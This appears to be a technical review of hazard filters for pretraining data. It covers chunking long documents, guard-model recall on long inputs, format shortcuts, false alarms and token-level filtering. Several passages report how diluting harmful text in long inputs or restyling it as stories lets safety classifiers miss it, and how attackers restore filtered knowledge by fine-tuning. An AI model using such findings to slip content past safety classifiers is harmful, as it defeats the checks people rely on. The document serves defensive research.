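When errors are correlated, fewer books trigger a false alarm, but the losses are concentrated in certain subjects. Suppose one book in 50 is about virology, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the chunks in those books and makes no mistakes elsewhere. The average is still 0.1% per chunk. Only 1.7% of all books now trigger a false alarm, but that includes 87% of the virology books, even if the errors within each book are independent. A false-positive rate measured on single chunks would not reveal this concentration.

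A compromise is to average the two highest scores, so that a single outlier counts for less. Ronchetti found that this gave an AUC of 0.828 on long prompts, compared with 0.815 for the single highest score, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In the 16-chunk example, the top two scores average 0.485, just below the threshold of 0.5. The method works better if the chunks overlap enough for a hazardous passage to appear in two of them.

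### How large the chunks should be

Taking the highest chunk score keeps harmless text in other chunks from lowering a hazardous passage's score, but harmless text in the same chunk can still lower it. A 200-token passage makes up 2.4% of a full 8,192-token ModernBERT chunk and 39% of a 512-token chunk. Smaller chunks make the passage stand out more, but they also create more chances for false alarms and provide less context for each decision.

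A cut can also fall in the middle of the hazardous passage. Overlapping chunks prevent this, but the model has to process more text. Ronchetti's text chunks of about 256 tokens overlap by 64, which adds about a third to the amount of text processed. Cadigan and colleagues start a new 256-token window every 64 tokens, so their model processes most of the text four times.

The last chunk of a document can be very short. If a document has 8,200 tokens and the window holds 8,192, a simple cut leaves a fragment of eight tokens. Under the highest-score rule, an erratic score for that fragment can cause the whole document to be flagged. Starting the last chunk earlier, so that it is full length, avoids the problem.

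Finally, the chunks should be about as long as the texts the classifier learned from. When all of kNNGuard's stored examples were short, the part that uses a language model's internal representations had an AUC of 0.74 on short prompts but only 0.55 on long ones, which is close to guessing. Comparing long prompts with long examples raised the AUC on long prompts to 0.72. Scoring several positions in the text instead of only the last raised it to 0.83.

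### Sampling chunks at random

Reading only a random selection of chunks caps the computation needed per document. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (Cabrera-Diego, 2025) uses this method to sort legal documents into 18 types, such as treaties, contracts and witness statements. The classifier reads chunks of up to 128 tokens. Over 30 test runs, the median F-score was 0.871 with 20 chunks per document and 0.898 with 62.

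These scores are good partly because the samples often covered most of the text. Half of the documents had no more than 62 paragraphs, although the software split long paragraphs into several chunks. Evidence of a document's type also tends to appear throughout the text, so a treaty, for example, is recognizable from almost any page.

Random sampling is likely to miss a single hazardous passage in a long document. A 100,000-token book contains about 780 chunks of 128 tokens, so a sample of 62 has only an 8% chance of including a particular one. Even with ten hazardous chunks scattered through the book, the chance of reading at least one is only a little over half. The verdict also depends on which chunks are sampled. With the 20-chunk model, the F-score varied between 0.860 and 0.887 on the same test documents. Fixing the random seed would make a filter's decisions repeatable for an auditor,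 but would not help it find more hazardous passages.

### Learning which passages matter

MIL-BERT, published in August 2026, learns which passages to use. It relies on multiple instance learning, in which each training label applies to a whole collection of items. In the classic version, a collection is positive if at least one of its items is. In MIL-BERT, the collection is a document and the items are its 256-token windows. The method suits hazard filters because it doesn't require anyone to mark the relevant passages, and hazard labels usually apply to whole documents.

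Training on a very long document normally takes a great deal of memory, because the computer has to store intermediate results for every window in order to adjust the model. Cadigan and colleagues avoid this in two passes:

1. The model scores every window without storing the intermediate results.
2. A component called a selector picks the highest-scoring window for each possible label.
3. The model reads the selected windows again, this time storing what it needs, and training adjusts it on those alone.

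The shortcut gives the same adjustment as the full calculation because only the highest-scoring window affects a maximum. If *f* is the model's score and *x*\* the window with the highest score,

∇ max<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = ∇*f*(*x*\*).

Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected windows, not on the document's length, although computing time still grows with length. The researchers trained on collections of up to about 880,000 tokens.

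MIL-BERT reached an average F1 score of 0.37 across 32 kinds of trigger warning, slightly above the previous best of 0.352. Although it was trained only on labels for whole stories, it classified individual passages correctly 71% of the time, about as often as a classifier trained on labelled passages (70%). Mixtral, a prompted language model, was correct 75% of the time. Training on whole-document labels worked less well for political bias, where the model reached an F1 score of 0.87 on news outlets but only 0.39 on single articles.

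The method depends on one or a few passages being enough to decide the label, a property the researchers call signal locality. It predicted celebrities' gender and occupation from their tweets better than earlier systems did, but it was worse at predicting age and fame, which a single tweet seldom reveals. It scored 69 on the European Union laws in a benchmark from *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022), below the 73 scored by a BERT model that reads only the first 512 tokens.

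Instructions for making something dangerous are probably concentrated in one part of a document more often than clues to an author's age are, but nobody has published a test of MIL-BERT on weapons text. In a hazard filter, it would let a reviewer check the window behind a decision instead of reading a whole thesis. Its training also includes long harmless documents and penalises the model when any of their windows scores too high, a correction that a classifier trained only on short texts never gets.

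### Reading the whole document at once

A model with a long enough window can skip chunking, but harmless text can still drown out a harmful passage. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful and harmless examples from safety tests inside Wikipedia text of up to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. Recall on the harmful examples fell by about 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. Four of the models show the range:

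| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

WildGuard's collapse is partly due to formatting, since nearly 40% of its replies on the longest inputs were unreadable and counted as wrong. The most robust model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless examples at every length, which is far too many for a corpus filter.

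Most of the loss in recall on long inputs comes from diluting the harmful text with other material, rather than from length itself. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% when the input was filled with copies of the harmful text, but from 76% to 25% when it was filled with Wikipedia text. In the six models examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful passage dropped by a factor of three to five as the input grew.

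The researchers recovered most of the performance lost on long inputs by splitting each input into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging the input if any chunk looked unsafe. They chose the chunk size, or no chunking, according to the input's length. The six models' average F1 score fell from 0.83 on the shortest inputs to 0.40 on the longest without chunking, and from 0.85 to 0.79 with it. Models that already handled long inputs well gained little.

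The test probably understates the false alarms that chunking would cause on a real corpus. The researchers removed any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guard models flagged as unsafe, so the filler contained few passages likely to trigger a false alarm. Chunking also raised F1 scores when the filler was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text, but half of those examples were harmful, so precision would be much lower on a corpus where hazards are rare. A prompted judge also needs its instructions repeated with every chunk, and adding a 1,000-token prompt to each 500-token chunk triples the number of tokens it processes.

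General-purpose models have similar trouble with long inputs. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on lists of unrelated sentences, asking which were toxic, offensive or hateful. The models missed more harmful sentences when the lists included more harmless ones. They usually did best on sentences near the beginning and worst on those near the end. They often estimated the number of harmful sentences about right but picked out the wrong ones.

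These models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may do better. But dilution could also cause errors in the labels used to train small classifiers. If Llama 3.3 missed short hazardous passages in long web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' ModernBERT probably learned to miss them too.

### Hazards spread over several chunks

Chunking works badly when the hazard lies in a combination of passages. In a baking book, one chapter might give the quantities, another the rising times and a third the oven temperatures. If each chunk scores 0.3, the average and the highest score are both 0.3, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the book.

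Treating the scores as independent probabilities and combining them doesn't solve this. Four chunks scored 0.3 each would give 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 0.76, which is high enough to flag the book. But 40 harmless chunks scored 0.02 each would give 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup> = 0.55, so the filter would also remove almost every long document.

Ronchetti's second task shows how hard it is to connect distant parts of a text. The guard model had to decide whether an answer at the end of the input agreed with a passage before it. Its AUC was 0.99 on inputs of up to 256 tokens, but at best 0.61 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. Scoring several positions in these longer inputs lowered the AUC to 0.56, because most of those positions came before the answer.

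A second model can combine information from the chunks. Cabrera-Diego's classifier turns each chunk into a list of numbers and feeds these lists, in document order, to a small network that makes the final decision. In principle, such a network could learn to connect quantities in one chunk with temperatures in another, but it would need training examples of hazards spread across chunks, and those are scarce.

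A prompted judge can also read a document's highest-scoring passages together. This removes most of the dilution while keeping passages from different chapters side by side. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* covers a similar method, CogLTX, which trains one model to select key sentences and another to classify them. CogLTX beat a truncated BERT on two of the four benchmark tasks and lost on the other two. None of the tasks involved hazards, and the method still fails if the first model gives all the relevant passages low scores.

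### Very short texts

Short texts can lack the context needed to classify them. A forum reply that reads "double the amount and keep it cold overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous, and a classifier can't distinguish the two without the rest of the thread. A web scraper that saves each reply as a separate document removes that context.

Models may flag too much when context is missing. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave Llama 3 single comments from a public toxicity dataset, it found 98% of the toxic ones but flagged 37% of all comments, although only 11% were toxic. Its precision was 28%, despite instructions to answer "no" when unsure.

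A developer can reduce this problem by joining replies from the same thread before scoring them, or by adding the page title to each one. Adding context also helps with chunks from the middle of a book, where a chapter heading may be enough to show what "it" refers to. The added text must be short enough that the score still depends mainly on the original text.

### Measuring accuracy by length

No public study of a hazard filter for training data reports accuracy by document length. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Towards Safer Pretraining* all give scores for documents of mixed lengths. The closest evidence is from guard models detecting chat-style harm inside Wikipedia articles, which is a different task from finding technical details in a thesis.

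The missing figures would be fairly easy to produce. To measure false alarms, a developer could run the filter on harmless documents grouped by length and subject. A false-positive rate of 3.9% would mean about 39 flags among 1,000 harmless books. Recall is harder to measure because long hazardous documents are rare, but the developer could insert passages of proxy knowledge at different points in long harmless documents, as Chen, Wu and Hu did with chat-style examples. The surrounding text should be on a related subject, since a paragraph of virology is easier to spot in a cookbook than in a microbiology textbook.

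## Changes of format, genre and style

The same facts can appear in a research paper, a lecture transcript, an exam question, a forum thread or the jumbled text that software extracts from a bad PDF. A hazard filter should treat them all alike. But a classifier learns from any feature that separates the hazardous documents in its training set from the harmless ones, and that can include their form. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it correlates with the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether a document is hazardous.

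Suppose a developer trains the bread filter on recipes from cookbooks and harmless articles from newspapers. Only the recipes have numbered steps, so the classifier could do well just by detecting those. It would flag instructions for assembling a wardrobe and miss a recipe explained in a letter. A test set from the same cookbooks and newspapers would not reveal either mistake.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a related effect in quality filters trained to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. These filters give higher scores to the good documents that least resemble web text, which aren't necessarily the best ones. A hazard classifier trained on virology papers and ordinary web pages might give its top scores to the most paper-like documents instead of the most dangerous ones.

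### Testing for a shortcut

The basic test is to keep a document's content fixed, change its form and compare the scores:

1. Take documents with known labels, and have a person or a language model rewrite each one in another form.
2. Check that the rewrite still contains the information that earned the original its label.
3. Score both versions and count how often the decision changes at the filter's threshold.
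4. As a control, have the same writer or model reword some documents without changing their form. If those scores move just as much, the new form is not the cause.

The developer needs separate counts of hazardous documents that drop below the threshold and harmless ones that rise above it, as well as the average change in score, because rises and falls cancel out in the average.

The largest public test of this kind is by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. Its instructions were to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu:

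| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, Wikipedia style | Pages that rose from 2 or below to pass a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's summary gives the figure for FineWeb-Edu as about 7% instead of 6%. Either figure is high for a filter that normally keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. In a second experiment, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten pages had higher average scores in every area.

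Style may not explain the whole increase. The rewriting could also have removed menus and advertisements or repaired garbled sentences, which would make a page more educational. These classifiers process only the first 512 tokens, so a more concise rewrite would also fit more of a long page's content within that limit. The experiment had no control rewrites to separate these effects.

The classifier may score pages too high partly because it was trained on inflated scores from Llama 3.1 70B. When master's students rated 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's written criteria, with three students rating each page, their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. The gap would probably be smaller on typical pages. Most web pages score low, but the researchers chose pages evenly across Llama's scores, so the sample probably contained an unusual number that Llama had overrated.

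*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that the FineWeb-Edu classifier responds to a page's topic and format. The researchers trained one language model on pages the classifier had selected, and another on random pages with the same proportions of topics and formats. The second model achieved 84% of the first one's average improvement over a model trained on unfiltered data. For another quality filter, based on fastText, the figure was 35%.

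These experiments concern quality rather than hazard. An encyclopedic style is some evidence that a page is educational, so it is reasonable for a quality classifier to score such pages higher. The same style is almost no evidence of whether a page is dangerous, unless style and hazard happen to be correlated in the training set. The effect on a hazard filter could therefore be much smaller than 7%, or larger if the filter's training documents came from only one genre.

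### Safety classifiers and restyled text

Tests of chatbot safety classifiers are closer in subject, though they use short replies instead of documents. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model restyle them. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each classifier missed:

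| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News style | Story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Each of the 50 harmful replies counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's increase comes from five replies and could partly be luck. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more, which is harder to attribute to luck. Llama Guard missed no more of the stories than of the originals, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. A change of style can therefore increase either misses or false alarms, depending on the classifier.

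Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested smaller changes of wording on six guard models. They generated several paraphrases of each text and counted how often at least one of them changed the verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the texts that a model had confidently called safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe.

The second range probably overstates the problem. The percentages look like fractions of small numbers (e.g. 35.71% is 5 out of 14), and every additional paraphrase is another chance for the verdict to change. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the model was arguably right to score the paraphrase as safer. In a separate test of the small language model that checked the paraphrases, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted as equivalent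 really were. A developer testing a hazard filter would have the same difficulty, because a rewrite that leaves out one crucial quantity may no longer be hazardous.

### Rewriting the training documents

One remedy is to show the classifier the same knowledge in several forms, as O'Brien and colleagues did with lecture, exam and article versions of each hazardous paper. The lecture and article prompts required the model to keep all technical terms, numbers and statistical findings. The lecture prompt also specified a conversational tone, rhetorical questions and cues for changing slides. The exam prompt specified multiple-choice questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. Each prompt included examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

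The researchers did not measure the benefit of the rewrites separately. They report no classifier trained without the rewrites and no scores for each form. Training a second ModernBERT classifier for comparison would have taken little compute. A fair test would need real lectures and exams with human labels, because testing on more Llama rewrites would favour the classifier trained on such rewrites.

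Rewriting can also create a new shortcut, because the rewritten texts were hazardous far more often than the other documents. On the broader test set of O'Brien and colleagues, a rule that flagged every Llama rewrite and nothing else would have 58% precision and 68% recall, for an F1 score of 0.62. Their blocklist of relevant words scored 0.61. There is no evidence that ModernBERT learned this rule, but the rule would have helped it fit the training data.

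To keep a classifier from using a document's form as a sign of hazard, a developer can make the hazardous share the same in every form, for instance by rewriting a random selection of all the papers. The developer could also use several models for the rewriting, so that no single model's style correlates with the label.

Three forms don't cover every kind of document in training data. A forum thread spreads information over short replies with slang and disagreements. A transcript of a real lecture contains hesitations and misheard technical terms, which a polished imitation lacks. Text from a badly extracted PDF can have words broken in two or lines from neighbouring columns mixed together, which may prevent word-list matches and cause classifier errors. Developers can imitate extraction errors by damaging clean training documents of both classes in the same ways. They can estimate how well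 a classifier would work on an unfamiliar form by leaving one form out of training and testing on it.

Another remedy is to train for consistency directly. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned their guard models to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of paraphrase *i* and *p̂* is a shared target for all *n* of them, training minimises

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p̂*|.

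This needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. Using the average score as the target made verdicts more stable partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell. A target that depended on how the scores were spread worked better. For instance, if a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest, the target stayed near the scores of the less safe majority. This target lowered the average rate of changed verdicts for all six models. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the rate fell from 45% to 25%, and accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

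Results were mixed on styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and imitation Shakespeare. Confident "unsafe" verdicts became more stable for all six models, but confident "safe" verdicts became less stable for three. Consistent scores can also be wrong. If a hazard classifier wrongly clears a paper, this training could teach it to clear the lecture version too.

### Harmless pages that look hazardous

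Form and vocabulary can also make harmless documents look hazardous. News reports, which *Towards Safer Pretraining* calls "reporting" pages, are the clearest example and account for most of HarmFormer's false alarms. Such a page may contain the same sentences as a hateful one and differ only in the surrounding text.

Only 59% of the pages HarmFormer flagged for hate and violence were toxic by its teacher model's labels, compared with 92% for sexual content, where quotation causes fewer problems. The teacher also has trouble with pages that report on hate or violence, so collecting more of its labels would not fix HarmFormer's mistakes on them. The developer would need to improve the teacher's prompt or have people label such pages.

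The damage from wrongly flagging neutral pages depends on how common they are. By the teacher's labels, 2.8% of the pages in C4 discuss hate or violence neutrally, and 0.3% promote it. A filter that wrongly flagged one in ten of the neutral pages would remove almost as many neutral pages as there are toxic pages on the subject. There are about six neutral pages for each toxic one in Common Crawl, nine in C4 and twelve in FineWeb. The team found that cleaned-up collections contain a larger share of news and a smaller share of shopping sites. A filter's precision on raw web pages may therefore overstate its precision on a corpus that has already been filtered for quality.

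News about disease plays a similar role for a filter aimed at biological knowledge. The random samples of removed text that O'Brien and colleagues published include an article about oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The filter also removed a Stack Exchange question about protecting compiled code from copying, and the researchers judged most of the removals from that site to be mistakes. The question-and-answer format may be the cause, but Stack Exchange may also contain so little hazardous biology that even a good classifier would have low precision there.

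Toxicity filters can also remove harmless text about people. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters by counting what each removed from sentences and pages mentioning named people, though they didn't check every removal for errors. The five most frequent matches for one word list included "slave" and "married to", which would catch historical writing and ordinary biographies. The top five for another list included "dick", which in text about named people is probably often short for Richard.

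Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation most frequently removed, although it was not among the five most common in the sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but it changes which women appear in the training data.

Text in a respectable style can still be harmful. The same researchers trained a quality filter to prefer pages resembling Wikipedia. It kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of the sentences flagged by the toxicity filters. A second filter, trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore slightly increased the proportion of flagged text. Some of the flags were false alarms, so the figures for truly toxic text could differ.

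### Checking each format separately

A filter that works on papers but fails on forums can still get a good overall score. WebOrganizer, a tool built by Wettig and colleagues, could help find such failures. It assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorial, comment section or question-and-answer forum. Its classifiers have 140 million parameters each, which is small enough to run on a large corpus. A developer could sample flagged and unflagged biology pages from every format and have people read them. This would show where false alarms are concentrated and might reveal some of the hazardous pages the filter missed.

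Grouping pages automatically by similarity would be a poor way to sample across formats. When Wettig and colleagues tried such grouping, the groups matched topics (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than formats (0.13). A sample spread evenly over such groups could still contain very few forum threads.

The filter being tested should not select the documents for these checks, for the same reason that the Deep Ignorance blocklist's recall was hard to trust. *DETER* notes a similar weakness in its medical experiments, where one classifier both selected the training data and defined some of the test sets, so those test sets may share the training data's blind spots.

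## Judging tokens instead of whole documents

A document filter keeps or removes a text as a whole, even when it reads the text in chunks. If a 300-page microbiology textbook contains two hazardous pages, the developer either loses 298 good pages or trains on the two bad ones. A filter that judged each token could remove the two pages and keep the rest.

The main test of this idea is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities but large enough to learn some medicine. They tried to remove medical content from FineWeb-Edu while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. They counted virology, drugs and human physiology as medical, but not public health, psychiatry or childcare.

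Models can learn from very short passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Medical text was also scattered across many documents. Their classifier found no medical tokens in only about 23% of documents, while 40% were up to a tenth medical and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents. Removing those documents discards about as many non-medical tokens as medical ones, and still leaves the medical passages scattered through the rest.

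A stricter document filter doesn't solve this. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) works out what remains when a developer filters chess games that contain a check and refills the collection with new games. If a share *b* of documents contains the target and the filter catches a share *γ* of those, the density of target material falls to

(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *bγ*)

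of its original level. About 94% of the chess games contain a check, so a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves two-thirds of the original density, because most of the replacement games contain checks as well. With medicine in 77% of documents, catching 90% of those would mean discarding 69% of the corpus, and about a third of the original density would remain.

Collections of hazardous papers also contain harmless text. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored sentences from the WMDP biology forget set by their similarity to hazard-related keywords. The method is crude, but at their chosen threshold it counted only 40.5% of the collection as hazardous, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had labelled the full text of every paper in the set hazardous.

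### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

People and language models can label documents fairly easily, but labelling millions of single tokens is much harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from inside another model. A language model represents each token it reads as a list of several thousand numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates this list into a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. It is trained to rebuild the original numbers from the active features. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject.

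The labelling had five steps:

1. Rathi and Radford took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical.
3. The researchers dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.
4. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning four or more standard deviations above their average.
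5. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

Rathi and Radford required two features because some are very broad. One, for example, responds to "references to health and medical information", and such features can also be active on ordinary biochemistry. The last step is meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". They chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that the labels contain systematic mistakes.

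### The token classifier

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the whole corpus would cost too much, so the researchers distilled the labels into a smaller classifier. Like an encoder, it uses the text on both sides of each token. They trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their representations of each token. A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier, then turned the result into a score:

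*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = σ(**w** · [**l**<sub>*i*</sub>, **r**<sub>*i*</sub>] + *b*).

Here **l**<sub>*i*</sub> and **r**<sub>*i*</sub> are the two models' representations of token *i*, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Having so few parameters makes the probe less likely to learn the quirks of noisy labels. The training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from a pool of 128,000 papers and web documents.

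| Model under the probe | F1 score on web documents |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| Small RoBERTa-style encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.834 |
| Paired models, 61 million each | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from PubMed | 0.877 |
| Paired models, 113 million each | 0.885 |
| Paired models, 224 million each | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models built for the task beat large general ones. The 61-million-parameter pair supports this, since it has less than a third of ModernBERT's parameters. But the final pair has about 448 million parameters in total, slightly more than ModernBERT. ModernBERT might also have done better with fine-tuning, which O'Brien and colleagues used, than with a probe on its frozen representations.

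The document-level classifier, a probe on the same 224-million pair, scored 0.941. That doesn't make it the better filter, because its test counts correct documents rather than correct tokens. The labels also differ. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the documents by reading whole texts, while the token labels came from the noisier autoencoder method, which limits how high a token classifier can score.

The document classifier would score much worse on individual tokens than on whole documents. Half the tokens in the documents it flags are harmless, so its token-level precision is 50%. Even if those documents contained every medical token in the corpus, its F1 score would be only 0.67.

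The token classifier's F1 score would also be lower on the corpus than on the test set. Its reported accuracy of 89% and F1 score of 0.894 are consistent only if roughly half the test tokens were medical. If a tenth of the corpus's tokens are medical and the classifier mislabels 11% of both medical and non-medical tokens, its precision is about 47%. A proper comparison of the two filters would require training language models on the data each one leaves.

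### Masking the loss or replacing the token

Deleting flagged tokens outright would leave broken sentences. Rathi and Radford tried two alternatives. In the first, loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but never learns to predict them. If *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, training minimises

*L* = −Σ (1 − *m*<sub>*i*</sub>) log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens).

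The text stays coherent, but the model can still learn something about medicine by using medical words to predict the harmless words after them. The second method, called removal, also replaces every flagged token with a placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text.

Loss masking does less harm when the classifier makes a mistake, because a wrongly flagged token still provides context for the words that follow. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about private information in code. Masking spans that a reference model found hard to predict during fine-tuning reduced the share of private values an attacker could extract to 2.3%, from 66.3%, and the model still learned the coding task. The same approach reached an F1 score of only 0.471 when used to find and redact credentials. Hazard filters would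 need another way of choosing tokens, since a reference model may find few spans in a published virology paper hard to predict.

### What token filtering gained

Rathi and Radford first trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical papers, token filtering did less damage to their performance on biology.

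They then compared models of different sizes by "compute slowdown":

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Because they gave larger models proportionally more text, training compute grows with roughly the square of model size. The model trained with document filtering was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal was about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

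The 7,000 figure is less reliable than the 30. The smallest unfiltered model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 appears to come from extrapolating a trend to models smaller than any the researchers trained. They also kept only the tokens in the medical test text that their autoencoder method labelled medical. This favours the token filter, because its classifier learned from labels made the same way.

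The gap was smaller on other tests. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, though the token-filtered ones did worse on one of them and on the medical part of MMLU. Answers to patients' questions differed more. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave contaminated food as the cause but named the wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes. Neither kind of filtering noticeably hurt scores in subjects far from medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

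Token removal was also harder to undo. To bring a 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed roughly nine times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after document filtering, but only about twice as much after loss masking.

### Training on coarse or weak labels

The autoencoder had 600 usable medical features, but it might have only a few for a narrow hazard, or none. Rathi and Radford therefore tested simpler labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then applied each label to every token in that text. This mislabels many tokens, since a medical article is full of ordinary words. Classifiers trained on these labels were still only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. The filters built from them were nearly as effective, though the gap in effectiveness widened as models grew.

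This may work because ordinary words also appear in the harmless documents. "However" appears under both labels, so it has little effect on the probe's predictions, while "catheter" nearly always appears under the medical label. A developer could therefore have a prompted judge label sentences, then use those labels to train a token filter.

A second experiment tested whether a strong classifier can be trained on a weak one's labels. The researchers trained weak probes on a pair of 13-million-parameter models, using up to half of the training data, and used them to label the other half. They then trained strong probes on the 224-million-parameter pair using only those labels. The strong token classifier did better than the weak one that produced its labels, but the strong document classifier did consistently worse than its weak counterpart.

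The difference may be partly due to the number of examples. Half the token data is about 4 million labels, compared with at most 64,000 for documents, so random mistakes have more chance to cancel out. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation. Bad labels can still harm token filters, as they found when they flipped labels at random.

### A later replication

*DETER*, published in November 2026, includes an independent rebuild of the token filter. The rebuild uses the same kind of paired models and autoencoder labels but requires three active features instead of two. The next table compares it with a document filter that removes 20% of the corpus. The token filter hides 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. "Loss" is how much worse each model is than an unfiltered model at predicting correct exam answers.

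| Model size (parameters) | Medical loss: documents / tokens | Biology loss: documents / tokens | Extra fine-tuning text needed after token filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 / 2.39 | 0.49 / 0.80 | 1.3 times |
| 224 million | 1.24 / 2.47 | 0.30 / 0.61 | 1.5 times |
| 521 million | 1.37 / 2.61 | 0.40 / 0.72 | 1.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 / 3.04 | 0.44 / 1.01 | 2.2 times |

The last column gives the fine-tuning text needed to restore medical knowledge as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering.

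Token filtering was clearly stronger, and its advantage grew with model size, as in the original study. But it also did about twice as much damage to biology. At each size, the ratio of medical to biology loss was nearly the same for both filters, so this comparison is no evidence that token filtering is more selective. It doesn't refute the original finding either, because *DETER* did not tune the two filters to do equal damage to medicine, and a stricter document filter might have hurt biology more. The gap in fine-tuning text is also much smaller than the original study's ninefold gap, though that came from a larger model.

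### Topic and influence

The classifier detects tokens about medicine, which aren't always the tokens that teach medicine, and the developer wants to remove the latter. In a bread recipe, "dough" and "yeast" are obviously about baking, while "two hours" and "230 C" could be about anything. A filter that hid only the baking words would leave the time and temperature a baker needs. Spreading labels to neighbouring tokens helps only if a relevant feature is at least slightly active on those neighbours.

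In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of the filtered Deep Ignorance models on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP biology forget set, then directly measured how much each token had improved its answers to WMDP biology questions. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

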